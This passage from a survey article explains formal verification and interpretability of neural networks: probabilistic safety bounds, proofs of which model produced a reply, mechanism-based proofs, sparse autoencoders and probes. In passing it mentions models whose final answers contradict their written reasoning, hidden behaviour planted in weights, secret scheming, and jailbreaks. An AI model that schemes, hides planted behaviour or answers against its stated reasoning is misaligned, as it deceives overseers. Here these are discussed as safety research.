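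- In the code test, the model continues a piece of C or C++ code, and the response fails if it matches a rule in a detector of insecure code.
- In the toxicity test, a response fails if a trained classifier, Detoxify, gives it or any beginning of it a score of at least 0.5.

Each test had 300 prompts, which combined ordinary benchmark requests with instructions designed to provoke a bad response. Responses could be at most 16 tokens long in the privacy test and 32 in the other two. A prompt in the code or toxicity test took about two minutes.

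In the table, a prompt is risky if its probability of failure is proven to be above 10%, safe if it is proven to be at most 10%, and undecided if the proven limits allow either.

| Model | Average limits on the probability of a non-toxic response | Code prompts: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.684 to 0.908 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.031 to 0.317 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
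| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.004 to 0.394 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.566 to 0.786 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.022 to 0.237 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The limits are tight enough to show that the two Qwen3 models wrote non-toxic text far more reliably on these prompts than the other three. However, the upper and lower limits are still 21 to 39 percentage points apart, and 40% to 54% of the prompts in the code test remained undecided. The "safe" label is also lenient, since it allows one response in ten to fail.

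The proofs depend on the detectors, so insecure code that matches none of the rules counts as secure, and "toxic" means whatever Detoxify scores as toxic. The bounds apply to tokens drawn from the model's raw probabilities and do not carry over to a product that selects tokens differently. Changing one word of the prompt also requires a new calculation. The most serious restriction is the length of the response. Thirty-two tokens are enough for a line or two of code, and the number of probable beginnings grows quickly as responses get longer, so the method is far from able to handle the thousand-line programs that people now get from language models.

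### Proofs and statistical certificates

Sampling gives a statistical guarantee and takes less computation than a proof. If none of 300 independently sampled responses fails, the probability of failure is below 1% with 95% confidence, because if it were 1% or more, 300 responses without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. This conclusion can be wrong by chance, whereas a deterministic bound is wrong only if the method or the calculation contains an error.

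Wadhwa and colleagues compare BEAVER with a program that draws random responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. In the toxicity test, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts with less than a quarter of the runs. But the other program also produces strict limits, whereas a developer who samples would normally accept statistical ones. The 2,500 runs allowed per prompt are enough for at least 78 responses of 32 tokens, and 78 independent samples give a 95% confidence interval no wider than about 24 percentage points. At this response length, BEAVER proves limits about as narrow without using more runs, and for four of the five models it needed only about 450 to 600 per prompt.

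Statistics is still necessary for any statement about prompts that nobody has verified. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a larger pool, so they can use the number of proven failures in the sample to estimate the failure rate in the whole pool. For each of the five models, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy pool are risky. The pool consists of adversarial prompts that they assembled, so the figure does not describe ordinary use.

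They also used the program to check whether a model's answer follows from the reasoning it writes first. They sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each of 10 code prompts from two reasoning models and kept those whose drafted code passed the detector. The final answer was provably risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other. Someone who judged the code by the reasoning alone would have missed the problem. The mismatch was much rarer in the toxicity test, where the answer was risky in 5.8% and 3.0% of the cases in which the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse.

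### Proving which model produced a reply

All these bounds hold for particular weights, and a customer using a model over the internet cannot see which weights produced a reply. A provider could secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker could alter the text in transit. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic solution. The provider commits to a model by publishing a short fingerprint of its weights. It then sends each reply with a proof that the model with this fingerprint produced it.

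Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, uses a proof called a zkSNARK, which the customer can check without having the model's weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the customer also learns nothing about the weights. A classic test for matrix multiplication shows the basic idea of checking a long calculation without repeating it. To check that AB = C for three large square tables of numbers, the checker picks a random list of numbers *r* and compares A(B*r*) with C*r*. This takes far less work than multiplying A by B, and a wrong C almost never passes. A zkSNARK gives a weaker guarantee than a Lean proof because passing proofs of false claims exist in principle, but cryptographers have good reason to think that nobody can find them with realistic computing power.

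The tests used Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 chip proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. Constantin writes that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

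Proving still takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, adds that requests are limited to 1,024 tokens and that the speed of 110 tokens per second requires batches of 24 requests, each of which takes almost four minutes. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes an alternative that needs less computation, in which the chips attest to the software they are running, but customers then have to trust the hardware.

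A proof of inference shows that a reply came from certain weights, but not that the reply is good. The proof is still valid if the model invents a court case, writes a program with a security hole, or has hidden behavior that someone planted in the weights before the provider published the fingerprint. An outside evaluator could run BEAVER or any other test on a set of weights, and customers could then use the proof to confirm that their replies came from the same weights.

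## Proofs built on a reverse-engineered mechanism

The limits from bound propagation tend to widen from layer to layer, and running the network on every input soon takes too long. The proof that a six-line program finds the largest number in a list avoids both problems because it follows how the program works. A proof about a network might do the same once somebody has worked out the network's mechanism. Proof length can then also test an explanation, because anyone who understands a network should be able to prove something about it in fewer steps than somebody who doesn't.

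### Finding the largest number by attention

Gross and colleagues tried this on their small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. They trained 151 from different random starting weights, and on average these answer 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers correctly.

Gross and colleagues found the mechanism from the weights of one network, then confirmed it with summary statistics for all 151. The single attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. A number's attention score hardly depends on its place in the list or on the number at the final position, where the network gives its answer. The score rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by 1. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, 38 receives about $e^{1.24} \approx 3.4$ times as much attention as 37. Even in a list with one 38 and three 37s, the 38 gets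 just over half of the attention.

Each proof consists of a program and a theorem. The program computes a number from a network's weights, and the theorem states that this number is a lower bound on the network's accuracy for any weights. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The explanation guides the program's design, but the theorem does not assume that the explanation is right. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the program uses the least favorable value. A wrong explanation therefore makes the bound low, but the bound still holds.

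The simplest program runs the network on every list. A much shorter proof relies on the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. Take a list whose largest number is *m*, and some wrong answer *t*. If we ignore the small effect of position, the network scores *m* above *t* exactly when

$$\sum_j e^{s(n_j)}\,\big(c(n_j) + d\big) < 0$$

Here $n_j$ is the number at position *j*, $s(n_j)$ is its attention score, and $c(n_j)$ is the amount by which attending to it favors *t* over *m*. The constant *d* is the contribution that bypasses the head, and it depends only on the last number and the two answers. Each number in the list adds its own term, so the sum for the list 20, 3, 50, 7 is the average of the sums for 20, 20, 50, 7 and 3, 3, 50, 7. If the network gets those two lists right, it must also get the original right. The program therefore only has to check lists containing only the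 largest number, the last number and at most one other value. There are on the order of 64<sup>3</sup>, or about 260,000, such combinations of values. The program assumes the worst ordering for each combination, and the proven accuracy falls to 95.3%.

Proofs that are even shorter must use the mechanism to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Numbers far below the largest get almost no attention, so the program treats them as a group and assumes that each has the worst effect any of them could have. It also computes worst cases for different parts of the network separately and adds them up, although they may come from different lists. Suppose one part contributes *y* and another −*y*, with *y* anywhere from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0, but the separate minima add up to −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving most of the shared variation into one of the parts before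 taking the minima, which raises the bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, without moving the shared variation | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Group the small numbers, with the cheapest treatment of attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |

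The figures are averages over the 151 networks, with operation counts rounded to a power of two. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies, 100 of which are variants that group the small numbers. Bounds were generally lower for shorter proofs. Among proofs of similar length, the bound also depended on the quality of the explanation. Some proofs replace the whole table of attention scores with a single "size" value for each number, and their bounds tended to be higher for networks in which this replacement was more accurate.

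### Errors that compound

Replacing the finished table of attention scores with one value per number causes only a small error. But the table is the product of several trained tables, and multiplying them is a large part of the computation. Gross and colleagues tried to avoid this computation by simplifying each trained table separately. This made the worst-case error of the product orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the bound on accuracy was worthless.

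A proof has to allow for the possibility that all the small errors point in the same direction. If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 1, but it could be as large as 100. Unless the proof can show why the errors don't line up, it has to use 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks there is no short, humanly understandable explanation of why they don't. The networks they studied had only one layer, and the errors can grow further with each additional layer.

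Their networks also had no feed-forward layers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that have one and that add two numbers *a* and *b* on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the feed-forward layer and what comes out, but not how it gets from one to the other. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. For a few frequencies *w*,

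$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b) + \varphi)\big)\,\cos(wc + 2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The right-hand side is largest when the answer *c* equals *a* + *b*. Each neuron contributes one narrow rectangle to the area under the curve. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so a narrow rectangle can have only a small error, and a program can add up the possible errors in one pass over the neurons instead of running the network on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, this calculation proves that the layer's error is at most 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. The actual error is 3% to 5%. Much of the gap arises because overestimates partly cancel neighboring underestimates, and the researchers know no quick way to account for this.

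*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs to compare rival explanations. The networks it studies are given two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and learn to predict the result of carrying out one after the other. Wu and colleagues proposed a new explanation and wrote a program that builds an idealized network which follows it exactly. Because the idealized network is symmetric, a single run is enough to find how far the right answer's score leads the others for every input. The program then calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealized ones, and counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than this limit.

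Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every input. The average bound was 50.4%, but hardly any network was near it. The bound was close to 100% for about half of them and 0% for the rest. When the researchers inspected the weights of the networks with a 0% bound, they found that many departed from the explanation in specific ways, for instance by lacking some of the neurons it requires.

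An older explanation, that each neuron treats certain sets of rearrangements alike, gave a bound of 0% for every network. Its proponents had supported it with interventions on the networks. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the explanation cannot be right, and the results still appeared to support it. A good bound is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than such interventions. But a bound of 0% does not refute an explanation, because the program may have produced a lower bound than necessary.

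### Proving that a circuit matches the network

All this work uses an explanation of a network to prove a statement about the network's accuracy or error. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead prove that the explanation itself, a circuit, gives nearly the same outputs as the whole network.

Researchers usually test whether a circuit reproduces a network's output by keeping the circuit, replacing all other activations with constants, and comparing outputs on a sample of inputs. To cover every input in a region, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy reduced to the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier based on bound propagation then proves that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. In a variant, the full network and the circuit receive different inputs, and the full network supplies the replacement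 activations. The proof then holds for every set of replacement values that inputs in a region can produce.

They applied the method to small, unmodified image-recognition networks. On four standard datasets, circuits found by sampling matched the network throughout the region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. Circuits found with the verifier match in every case, because the search removes a component only if the proof succeeds without it. These circuits have one to three more components on average. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, a search with the verifier took about 50 minutes, compared with a fraction of a second for sampling.

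A proven circuit may still contain parts that it doesn't need. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four levels of minimality, of which the weakest is the quasi-minimal circuit of Adolfi and colleagues. Their example is a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. It has six components that compute

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0$$

where ⊕ is 1 if exactly one of its two arguments is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕, so equal terms cancel and the output is always $x_2$.

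| Level | Condition on a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | $v_1, \dots, v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

The circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$ is not subset-minimal because $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel, so we can remove them together. The example also shows that two faithful, subset-minimal circuits can work differently. Here, $v_1$ reads the answer directly, while $v_2$ and $v_4$ compute it indirectly.

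A simple search that removes components one at a time can stop at a circuit that is not subset-minimal, meaning that it still contains a smaller faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. This condition holds when the proof covers both the inputs and the activations that replace those of removed components, the replacements come from a range at least as wide as the inputs, and the network can freely combine activations from different inputs. Finding a cardinally minimal circuit, which has the fewest components of any faithful circuit, takes even longer. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that today's verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

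### Changing the model first

If ordinary networks are too tangled to analyze, developers can train less tangled ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each table of weights. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections to follow.

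They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that still performs well when the rest of the model is fixed at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. The one for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron in the first feed-forward block detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which gives the mark's type.

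Another circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and lead the model to treat a nested list as flat. The full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a surprising failure is a demanding test of an explanation, but it does not prove the explanation. Gao and colleagues caution that fixing activations at their averages is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

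Sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them to ever match the most capable models, and have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Within that range, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights seem to be explainable one by one, a far larger fraction than in an ordinary model.

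Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, turns claims about circuits into formulas for an SMT solver. Suppose someone proposes that a circuit *C* does the same as a short program *P* on a set of inputs *D*. The solver receives an exact description of both and looks for an input with

$$x \in D, \qquad C(x) \ne P(x)$$

If the solver establishes that *D* contains no counterexample, the claim is proved for all of *D*. For one of Gao and colleagues' circuits, a proposed program agreed with every example used to select it, but the solver found an input on which the program chose a double quotation mark and the circuit a single one. The solver worked with a small stand-in network fitted to the circuit, because the circuit itself was too hard to encode.

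Somani verified circuits directly in a transformer with about 8,000 weights. A model the size of GPT-2 small had to change considerably first:

- He trained it with a piecewise linear function in place of softmax, and with a variant of ReLU in the feed-forward blocks.
- He then removed all 25 normalization steps, which rescale the lists of numbers using square roots and divisions, and trained the model further to compensate.
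- He replaced two attention heads with short programs that decide where to attend from the tokens and their positions.
- Finally, he retrained only the tables that carry information through those two heads and froze all the other weights.

The resulting circuit runs from the token table through the first feed-forward block and one of the programmed heads to the output. Somani proved four properties of the circuit for 1,280 listed prompts. It always chooses the correct quotation mark of the two, and changes to irrelevant text don't affect the choice. Each of its three connections is necessary for some of the prompts. The choice stays the same if every number in the final activation changes by up to 0.01. The check took 67 seconds.

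As Somani points out, running the 1,280 prompts on a computer could confirm the first of these properties, but not the last, which covers infinitely many activations. The proof also does not explain how the original model closes quotations. Before installing the programs, he disabled both heads, and the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so other parts of it can also produce the answer. When he searched the original model for circuits, he repeatedly found ones that were almost always right. One circuit for closing brackets was right on every prompt used to find it but wrong on 9 of 256 new ones. He found a circuit that was right on all of a later set of 512 only by including all 144 attention heads. He concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify".

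### The dispute over provably safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from small circuits to the most capable AI systems. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its algorithm as a Python program, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the program adds any numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. He argues that it should be illegal to build AI with general human-level abilities without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them.

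The Dafny proof is about the extracted program. To benefit from it, a user has to run the program instead of the network or prove that the two agree. For addition, the program can easily replace the network, but nobody has extracted a program that does what a chatbot does.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the proposal in more general terms. A system is guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee, such as a bound on a probability, based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, the specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model, which becomes part of the trusted base.

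*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) mainly criticizes the world model. Formal proofs start from a complete set of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Dickson argues that even with such rules, a prover would need accurate models and data about the initial state of the world, which would be very hard to obtain. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that one proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers still don't know what much of human RNA does. He welcomes formally verified software tools but does not think they can replace work on the safety of general AI systems, in part because developers who limited themselves to such tools would lose to competitors.

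Dalrymple and colleagues do not require a complete model of the world. They say the detail needed depends on the specification, and that where the model is uncertain it should, if feasible, allow for more outcomes than can really occur. This answers Dickson for properties that depend on a few well-understood quantities, such as whether a robot arm stays below a certain speed. It is much less convincing for a property like "does not help anyone make a dangerous virus", because a model that allows for everything biologists don't know would rule out almost any useful answer. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that attempts to specify correct behavior face fundamental as well as practical limits. Part of the argument is that the problem of an AI system verifying the meaning of its own output is NP-complete even in simplified forms. Like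 the theorems about network verification, this result concerns only the worst case.

Steve Omohundro, who developed the case for provably safe AI with Tegmark, replied to Dickson in the comments. He argued that developers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. The halting problem is then no obstacle, since nobody has to verify arbitrary software. He also expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which would make many more applications possible. Better provers make proofs easier to produce, but they don't supply the missing rules of biology or define which outcomes count as harm. Another participant strongly supported designing code so that it comes with a proof, but still found the proposals that Dickson criticizes "wildly unrealistic".

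Formal verification is hard to scale even where the rules are complete. Chip designers prove small parts of a processor correct but still rely on randomized simulation to test the whole. Proving one division circuit correct took 7.5 hours of computation. Supporters of verification answer that such a proof has to be found only once, and that engineers can combine proofs of separate components.

A more modest aim is to prove statements that hold without exception over a limited set of inputs. Engineers can prove that a particular routine in a web browser never writes outside its own memory, even though nobody can prove that the browser will never crash. For a language model, such a statement might be that a certain circuit never activates a forbidden feature on a listed set of prompts, or that a repair removes a fault and changes nothing else on that set. Somani's result has this form. It doesn't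 require a model of the whole world, but it also doesn't cover other inputs, which a user or attacker can easily supply. The claim fails on a short synthetic input that Somani's solver found outside the set of 1,280 prompts.

### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might deal with compounding errors by replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their work, pursues this approach and has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. It develops heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity from a network's structure without proving a bound on it. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* introduced the idea, and ARC's Mark Xu discussed the paper on the podcast AXRP in 2023.

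The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated unless somebody gives a reason to think otherwise. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes this as deciding which parts of a system to treat as noise. Suppose two neurons are each active on 10% of inputs. The first estimate is that both are active at once on 1% of inputs. If someone points out that they respond to the same word, the estimate rises. For the 10,000 small errors with random signs, the presumption gives a typical sum of about 1, whereas a proof has to allow for 100. But such an estimate can be wrong even if every step of the argument is right, because an unnoticed connection may change the result.

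The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Competing with sampling* allows the explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. An algorithm uses the explanation to estimate the average result of some test of the model's outputs. ARC conjectures that a method of this kind can always do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

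Sampling works poorly when the behavior is rare. If a model does something disastrous once in a billion responses, a million samples will almost certainly miss it. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton reports that methods that use a model's internals estimate such probabilities better than plain sampling. His team has since turned to theory and to simpler networks with random weights. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the group now has an algorithm that uses the weights of a multi-layer perceptron to estimate its average output on random inputs, with less computation than sampling. The algorithm's accuracy is guaranteed only on average over possible weights. Trained networks don't have random weights, so the result does not yet cover the networks that people use.

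ARC hopes to use such explanations to detect misalignment, i.e. a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critic doubted that the explanations would contain the information needed for this. An explanation can't cover every detail of a network, so it would have to include secret scheming even when this doesn't affect the model's measured performance, while leaving out all the other details that don't affect it. The critic saw no way to achieve this. A researcher who had recently returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the group has much clearer answers to most of these questions than a year earlier, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

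## Experiments in which the right explanation is known in advance

Proofs that follow a network's mechanism have so far covered only small or heavily modified networks. For larger models, researchers rely on tools that look for patterns in the activations or show the effects of changing them. These tools provide evidence instead of proof, and they can appear to support a wrong explanation, as Wu and colleagues found. Researchers can test how far to trust a tool by trying it on a network for which they already know the answer, because they built in the mechanism or trained the model to have a particular secret.

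### Probes and patching

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model registers that a request is harmful. They run it on many requests that people have labeled as harmful or harmless, and save the activation *x* at one layer for each. A linear probe computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

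where $w \cdot x$ multiplies each number in *x* by the matching number in *w* and adds up the results. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for harmful requests and close to 0 for harmless ones. The model's own weights don't change. If the probe also works on new requests, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. For example, a model might encode the language of a text in an activation that no later layer reads. The probe may also have learned something that only correlates with the label. If all the harmful requests in a dataset are commands and many of the harmless ones are questions, a probe that detects question marks will do well.

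Patching tests whether an activation affects a model's output. Researchers run the model on two texts and copy an activation from one run into the other. For example, if the model is completing a sentence about which country Paris is in, they can replace its activation for "Paris" with the one for "Tokyo". If the model then answers "Japan", that activation carried information about the country, and later layers used it. Repeating this one component at a time shows which parts of the network matter for a task.

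Copying a whole activation transfers everything the model has stored about Tokyo, not just its country. A test called RAVEL checks for more precise edits, which make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. Patching can also put a network into a state that no ordinary text produces. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a debate about patches that may activate normally dormant pathways. If they do, the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism.

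### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what researchers thought to look for. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to list a model's features without choosing them beforehand. This method relies on the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents more features than an activation has numbers by giving each feature a direction and using only a few at a time (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*).

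A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation *x* as a sum of directions from a long learned list. One half, the encoder, computes a coefficient $z_j \ge 0$ for each direction. The other half, the decoder, holds the directions $d_j$ and adds them up (apart from a constant) to give the reconstruction

$$\hat{x} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

The list is often 16 to 64 times as long as the activation. Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

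$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, so it makes the reconstruction accurate. The second adds up the coefficients and pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

The second term is necessary because a long list offers many ways to write the same activation. Take activations of only two numbers and three features with the directions

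$$d_1 = (1, 0),\quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The activation $(-1, \sqrt3)$ equals $2d_2$ and also $d_1 + 3d_2 + d_3$. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the first term is the same for both. The coefficients add up to 2 in one case and 5 in the other, so training favors the version with only the second feature. If all three features were present, this would be the wrong answer. Sparsity is an assumption about how the model works, and a good reconstruction doesn't confirm it.

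Features have no labels after training, so a language model usually writes a short description of what each one stands for, based on the texts that activate it most. A common way to score the description is to have another language model use it to predict which of a set of new texts activate the feature.

### Networks with a built-in algorithm

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers know which part of the network carries out each step of the program, so they can check whether an interpretability tool finds that part. But the weights don't come from training, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings from compiled networks may not carry over to trained ones.

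*InterpBench* (2024) partly closes this gap with 86 transformers that acquired their circuits in training. Eighty-five implement Tracr programs, and one implements a circuit from earlier research. The training method patches activations and adjusts the weights until each patch has the effect that the program predicts, while keeping the rest of the network from influencing the output. *InterpBench* also compares five automatic circuit-finding methods and reports that such methods behave similarly on these transformers and on natural ones.

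Such a benchmark has one correct answer because its creators built it in, but an ordinary network may have several. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is so small that they could try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behavior perfectly. On average, they found about 536 consistent ways to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates such as AND and OR.

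They also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. One algorithm for two inputs *a* and *b* computes "*a* OR *b*" and "*a* AND *b*", and returns 1 if the first is 1 and the second is 0. For the inputs 0 and 0, both intermediate values are 0 and so is the result. If certain neurons store "*a* OR *b*", replacing their activations with the ones from the inputs 0 and 1 sets that value to 1 and leaves the other at 0, so the output should change to 1. A match between the algorithm and the network passes a strict patching test if the network's output is what the algorithm predicts after every such replacement. The researchers tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

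Larger networks were more ambiguous. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that had to learn up to four logic gates at once had fewer readings. Models that use their neurons for many tasks may therefore allow fewer rival explanations, but Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale would have to show why.

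Passing a patching test doesn't rule out the alternative explanations, so it isn't enough to show which algorithm a network uses. This ambiguity may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network, since any of the explanations may be good enough for that.

### Known features and random baselines

A sparse autoencoder is meant to find a model's features, but nobody has a complete list of a language model's features to check the results against. Korznikov and colleagues therefore generated artificial activations from features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four widely used kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations, with the total number of features and the number active at once set to the correct values.

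When every feature was equally common, one kind, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. It keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. The other three recovered almost none, although their explained variance was about 0.67. (Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.) When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, which is a serious problem for anyone looking for a rare and dangerous behavior.

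These artificial activations are easier than real ones in that the superposition hypothesis is true by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, argue that an autoencoder that fails even here is unlikely to work on a language model. Their artificial features are correlated and form hierarchies. They found that a more elaborate autoencoder design improved its reconstructions by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true features.

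On real activations, researchers can at least compare an autoencoder with one that has learned less. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B while holding some parts at or near random values. In one version, each decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point. This autoencoder scored 0.79 for reconstruction, compared with 0.85 for a normal one. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions of its features, 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on the RAVEL benchmark.

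However, "close" only meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which allows up to 36% of a direction's squared length to be learned. With completely fixed directions, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and the RAVEL score to around 0.6, but identifying a concept was no harder than before. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance.

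In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing about language. In many settings, these autoencoders had similar scores to those for trained transformers, both for reconstruction and for the descriptions of their features. A random transformer still computes different activations for different tokens, so a feature can respond consistently to one word and get a high-scoring description. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature plays a part in anything the model has learned to do.

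Some tests are better than others at detecting a useless autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes an experiment that ran six standard tests on two sabotaged autoencoders. For the first, the researchers shuffled the decoder so that each feature had the wrong direction. Three of the tests, including the one that scores descriptions, missed the damage because they only examine the encoder. RAVEL and two others detected it. The second autoencoder was random throughout and scored far below the real one on all six tests, so real autoencoders do learn something. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves.

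### Detecting harmful requests

A tool may be useful even if it doesn't find the true features. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on the practical task of using a Gemma model's activations to recognize requests with harmful intent. Some requests contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick a model into complying. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks absent from the training data.

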